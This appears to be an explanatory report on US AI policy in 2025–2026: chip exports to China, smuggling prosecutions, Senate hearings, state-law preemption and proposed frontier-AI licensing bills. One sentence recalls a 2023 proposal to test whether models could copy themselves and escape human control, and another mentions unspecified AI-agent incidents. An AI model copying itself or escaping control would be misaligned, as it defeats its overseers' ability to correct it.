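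For months, few H200 chips reached China. In July, more Chinese companies had American licenses but deliveries were negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China was requiring its own import licenses, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required the companies to keep most of them outside mainland China. Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

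Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 H200s, more than the diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed India in three years. On 17 November, the day after new American export rules came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

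### The arguments for and against selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for the H200 decision. He has argued that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". His case resembles the one the four witnesses made about third countries. He argues that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write software for them, and that revenue from China pays for American research. If Nvidia leaves, in his view, Huawei gains customers whose money and experience help it improve.

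Opponents answer that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. They argue that every H200 sold to these companies helps them train models that compete with American ones abroad, and may help the Chinese military. They also doubt that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, since its government has wanted a domestic chip industry for years and will support Huawei whatever Nvidia does.

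Beijing's actions in 2026 support the opponents on this last point. The government made companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which let them use American computing power but reserved much of the domestic market for Chinese chips. American sales under those terms strengthen Chinese AI developers without taking many customers from Huawei. Revenue is still a reason to sell, but $2.4 billion is little for Nvidia, which has more demand elsewhere than it can easily meet.

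Some members of Congress wanted to take part of the decision away from the president. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can with arms sales.

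### Smuggling and the Huang testimony

Besides licensed sales, chips can reach China through smuggling. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. A few weeks before the estimate, Huang had said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

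Prosecutors have since brought several cases. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with using a fake real estate business to send about 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. On 8 December, the day Trump announced that H200s could be sold to China, the Justice Department described a network in Texas that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some under false labels.

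In a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men of diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the weeks around the Senate hearing, and that the men set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the charges are true, they show a weakness in Smith's proposal to replace caps with security standards, because even a physical inspection can fail. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include location verification. This would detect chips that had been moved, but not a Chinese company renting computing power in a data center abroad.

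On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott of South Carolina: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

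Senators asked about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang denied giving the executive confidential information (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

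This defense concerns only what Nvidia believed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) considers how many chips reached China, among other questions the testimony did not settle. Huang described a new Nvidia technology, Fleet Intelligence, that helps detect smuggling, but conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Huang also partly answered the question Cruz had asked a year and a half earlier. He wanted the world's AI infrastructure built on American technology and America to get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. That would allow sales of older chips to China, though he did not say how old or how many. He left the decision to the government. The government had approved sales of H200s to China, but shipments had stopped, and Nvidia had announced no date for resuming them.

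## Light regulation, standards and state laws

The four executives also wanted light, uniform rules at home, which Cruz had argued for in his opening statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said Washington had left the internet mostly alone in the 1990s. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. Productivity and investment then boomed, he said, while Europe regulated heavily and fell behind. Cruz thought the Biden administration had started to follow Europe with an executive order on AI that encouraged states to write their own laws. He promised a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation" and create a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products while the government relaxes some of its rules.

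### The comparison with Europe

The precedent for limiting state laws is weaker than Cruz suggested. The 1998 tax moratorium originally ran for three years, although Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. It covered only taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce. States could still enforce their consumer protection and fraud laws against internet companies.

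Cruz's main factual claim was that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993, that America's is now more than 50 percent larger, and that technology and shale oil and gas account for almost all of the difference. The sizes are about right at market exchange rates. But at those rates, the countries of today's EU had a larger economy than the United States in 2008, twelve years after the telecommunications law, because the euro was then very strong. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a better comparison in his 2024 report to the European Commission by adjusting for prices. He found that the EU's economy was about 12 percent smaller than America's in 2023. Some of this gap is due to faster American population growth. Output per person in the EU was 31 percent below the American level in 2002 and 34 percent below it in 2023.

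Cruz was right that technology matters a great deal. Draghi found that outside the main technology industries, European productivity kept pace with America's between 2000 and 2019. Shale matters much less. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the shale boom raised American output by about 1 percent between 2010 and 2015.

It is harder to say whether regulation caused Europe's weakness in technology. Cruz said a Commission report blamed regulation for the EU's 6 percent share of global funding for AI startups. That figure appears in Draghi's report, and Draghi does criticize Europe's technology rules, but he also blames fragmented national markets and a shortage of capital for growing companies. There is good evidence that some rules did harm. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, drove about a third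 of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. But American companies already dominated the internet by then. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen also found that American multinationals operating in Britain got more productivity out of information technology than other multinationals did under the same rules, and they attributed the difference to management.

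The European evidence supports uniform rules better than light ones. Intrator told Schmitt that CoreWeave was worried about "balkanization" in Europe, with each country setting its own rules for investments that cost billions. A strict federal law would solve that problem just as well as a lenient one.

### Prior approval and self-regulation

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," and Su agreed. Smith warned that preapproval requirements, including those in the states, would slow innovation. Intrator said a patchwork of regulation would cause friction but did not address prior approval.

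The question misdescribed European law. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of models like OpenAI's to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a model, and these duties did not begin until August 2025. Cruz also called California's bill SB 1047 a kind of "DMV for AI model registration" that had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses of the legislature passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required safety plans and audits for very expensive models, but not state approval.

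Schatz said he knew of nobody on the committee who wanted European-style preapproval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient for now. Altman said "No", adding that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust the plane without doing their own safety tests. The comparison weakens his argument, because airlines can't fly a new type of airliner in the United States until the government has certified it.

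Altman was more open to regulation when the questions were less specific. Klobuchar had written a bill with John Thune, now the Republican majority leader, to set guardrails for the riskiest civilian uses of AI. She asked whether a risk-based approach was best, and Altman said it made a lot of sense. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked about independent evaluations "done voluntarily", and Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. Neither answer committed him to a specific legal duty. When Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked in writing whether guardrails were needed to prevent harmful uses of AI, Altman replied "Yes" and pointed to OpenAI's own usage policies.

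Markey had proposed a bill that would make companies check their algorithms for discrimination before using them, for example in decisions about mortgages or jobs. Altman and Smith both agreed that algorithms can discriminate. Markey objected to Altman's earlier advice that government should respond quickly as problems emerge, because he thought people were already being harmed.

### Altman's change of position

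Altman had been much more specific in May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape human control, and audits by independent experts. That plan would have allowed the government to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, whereas OpenAI makes the decision itself under the voluntary testing he described in 2025.

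Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a "notable shift in posture" for leaders such as Altman, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, took Altman's request for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" to mean no regulation at all. That goes a little too far, given what Altman told Schatz and Klobuchar, but Altman did not name any requirement that he thought the law should impose on the developers of the most advanced models.

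Altman explained his change of mind to Schatz by saying that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He gave no example of a rule that had changed his mind. He still had high expectations for the technology. His prepared statement says OpenAI expected to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in many fields, during Trump's term, and he told Fetterman that people should approach it with "humility and some caution". But OpenAI's commercial position had changed. In 2023 some critics suspected it of wanting licenses to keep smaller competitors out. By 2025 it was competing with cheap open models, and delays would have hurt it more. The record can't show how much this influenced him.

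### Standards

Cantwell asked for yes-or-no answers on whether the country needs the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith each said yes. Smith then clarified that industry usually creates standards first and that they then go to NIST for adoption. Cantwell accepted this. Her office's transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), contains bracketed words that change her question to whether NIST should support the development of standards.

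The disagreement was partly about what a standard is. Cantwell gave examples of technical protocols such as HTTP, which lets computers exchange web pages and which few people consider a burden. Cruz said that "standards" is often a code word for regulations, and that standards had killed technology in Europe. Schmitt objected that NIST's voluntary guidance listed misinformation as a risk, which he associated with censorship. Altman told Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico that AI probably needs a new protocol as important as the web's, but that industry should find it before the government adopts anything, because a bad standard can set a field back.

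He was more supportive in his written answers, where he wanted NIST to improve the science of measuring what models can do, work with industry to develop standards for AI agents, and help reconcile different countries' rules so that American products could enter new markets. Smith wrote that even companies lack agreed ways to identify and test for the most likely risks, and suggested that NIST check whether existing tests are scientifically valid. This work matters for any form of regulation, because licenses and audits are of little use if nobody knows how to test a model.

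Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked what happens if the United States adopts no standards of its own. Smith pointed to privacy, where Congress never passed a national law and Europe passed two. As a result, most sizable American companies follow European privacy rules even in the United States. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing", Smith said. He recommended starting with Cruz's lightweight approach and winning support for it abroad. Smith's privacy example is awkward for Cruz because it shows Europe gaining influence over American companies by regulating first.

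### The moratorium on state laws

Lummis asked what a patchwork of state laws would do to American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad" because he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, and none of the other witnesses disagreed. Intrator feared building an expensive data center in a state that later restricted its use. In a written answer, Smith cited an industry estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, but the witnesses offered no comparable figure for AI.

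Cruz ended by asking the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). Altman was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Su wanted an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith said yes, adding that it would let the federal government lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". All four therefore supported replacing state rules with federal ones, and none endorsed a period without either.

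Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a proposal close to that three days later. Their text, part of a large budget bill, barred states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace them, which thezvi also criticized. OpenAI forecast that human-level AI would arrive well before the ten years ended.

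The House passed the budget bill by one vote on 22 May 2025. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the provision so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on Cruz's committee, negotiated a five-year compromise with him and then abandoned it, partly over protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

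### The SANDBOX Act and the executive order

Cruz introduced his promised bill, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents it as the first step in a five-part plan. AI companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or changed while they test a product or offer it temporarily, according to *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025). Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2750*, reports that waivers could last up to ten years in total and that some decisions would be due within 90 days.

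Supporters of Cruz's sandbox bill say that old rules block useful products. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives health care, transportation and finance as examples. Cruz insisted that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). The bill would waive federal rules, but the witnesses had been worried about state laws and a federal approval process that did not exist. The bill had not moved beyond Cruz's committee by the spring of 2026.

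Cruz has supported some regulation of AI. He and Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. In *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, Kraus (2026) credits him with the only major AI bill Congress had passed since the release of ChatGPT.

Republican leaders again tried to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but could not get the measure into the annual defense bill. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. A president can't cancel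 a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits and pressure. California had already passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York adopted a similar one that month. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

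### Federal control in 2026

The federal government then began to control releases itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models, and had stated that it did not require licensing. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice.

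The witnesses had asked for one light federal framework, no prior approval and rules that companies could plan around. Thirteen months later, they had nearly the opposite. The state laws remained, Congress had passed no framework, and the administration could use powers meant for exports to hold back a model. Under a licensing law like the one Altman proposed in 2023, developers would at least have known in advance what they had to show.

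Members of Congress offered several replacements. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but, in exchange, let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

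Public alarm grew after a series of incidents involving AI agents that summer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits, and urged them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing where Altman proposed licensing, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

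AI companies were also drafting legislation. Anthropic circulated a bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He argued that Anthropic's bill might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was.

By early December there were three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others.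 Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement Altman had called disastrous. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

The White House was acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported that its SI Force had given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Altman had proposed independent audits in 2023, and in 2025 he praised outside testing as something OpenAI already did voluntarily.
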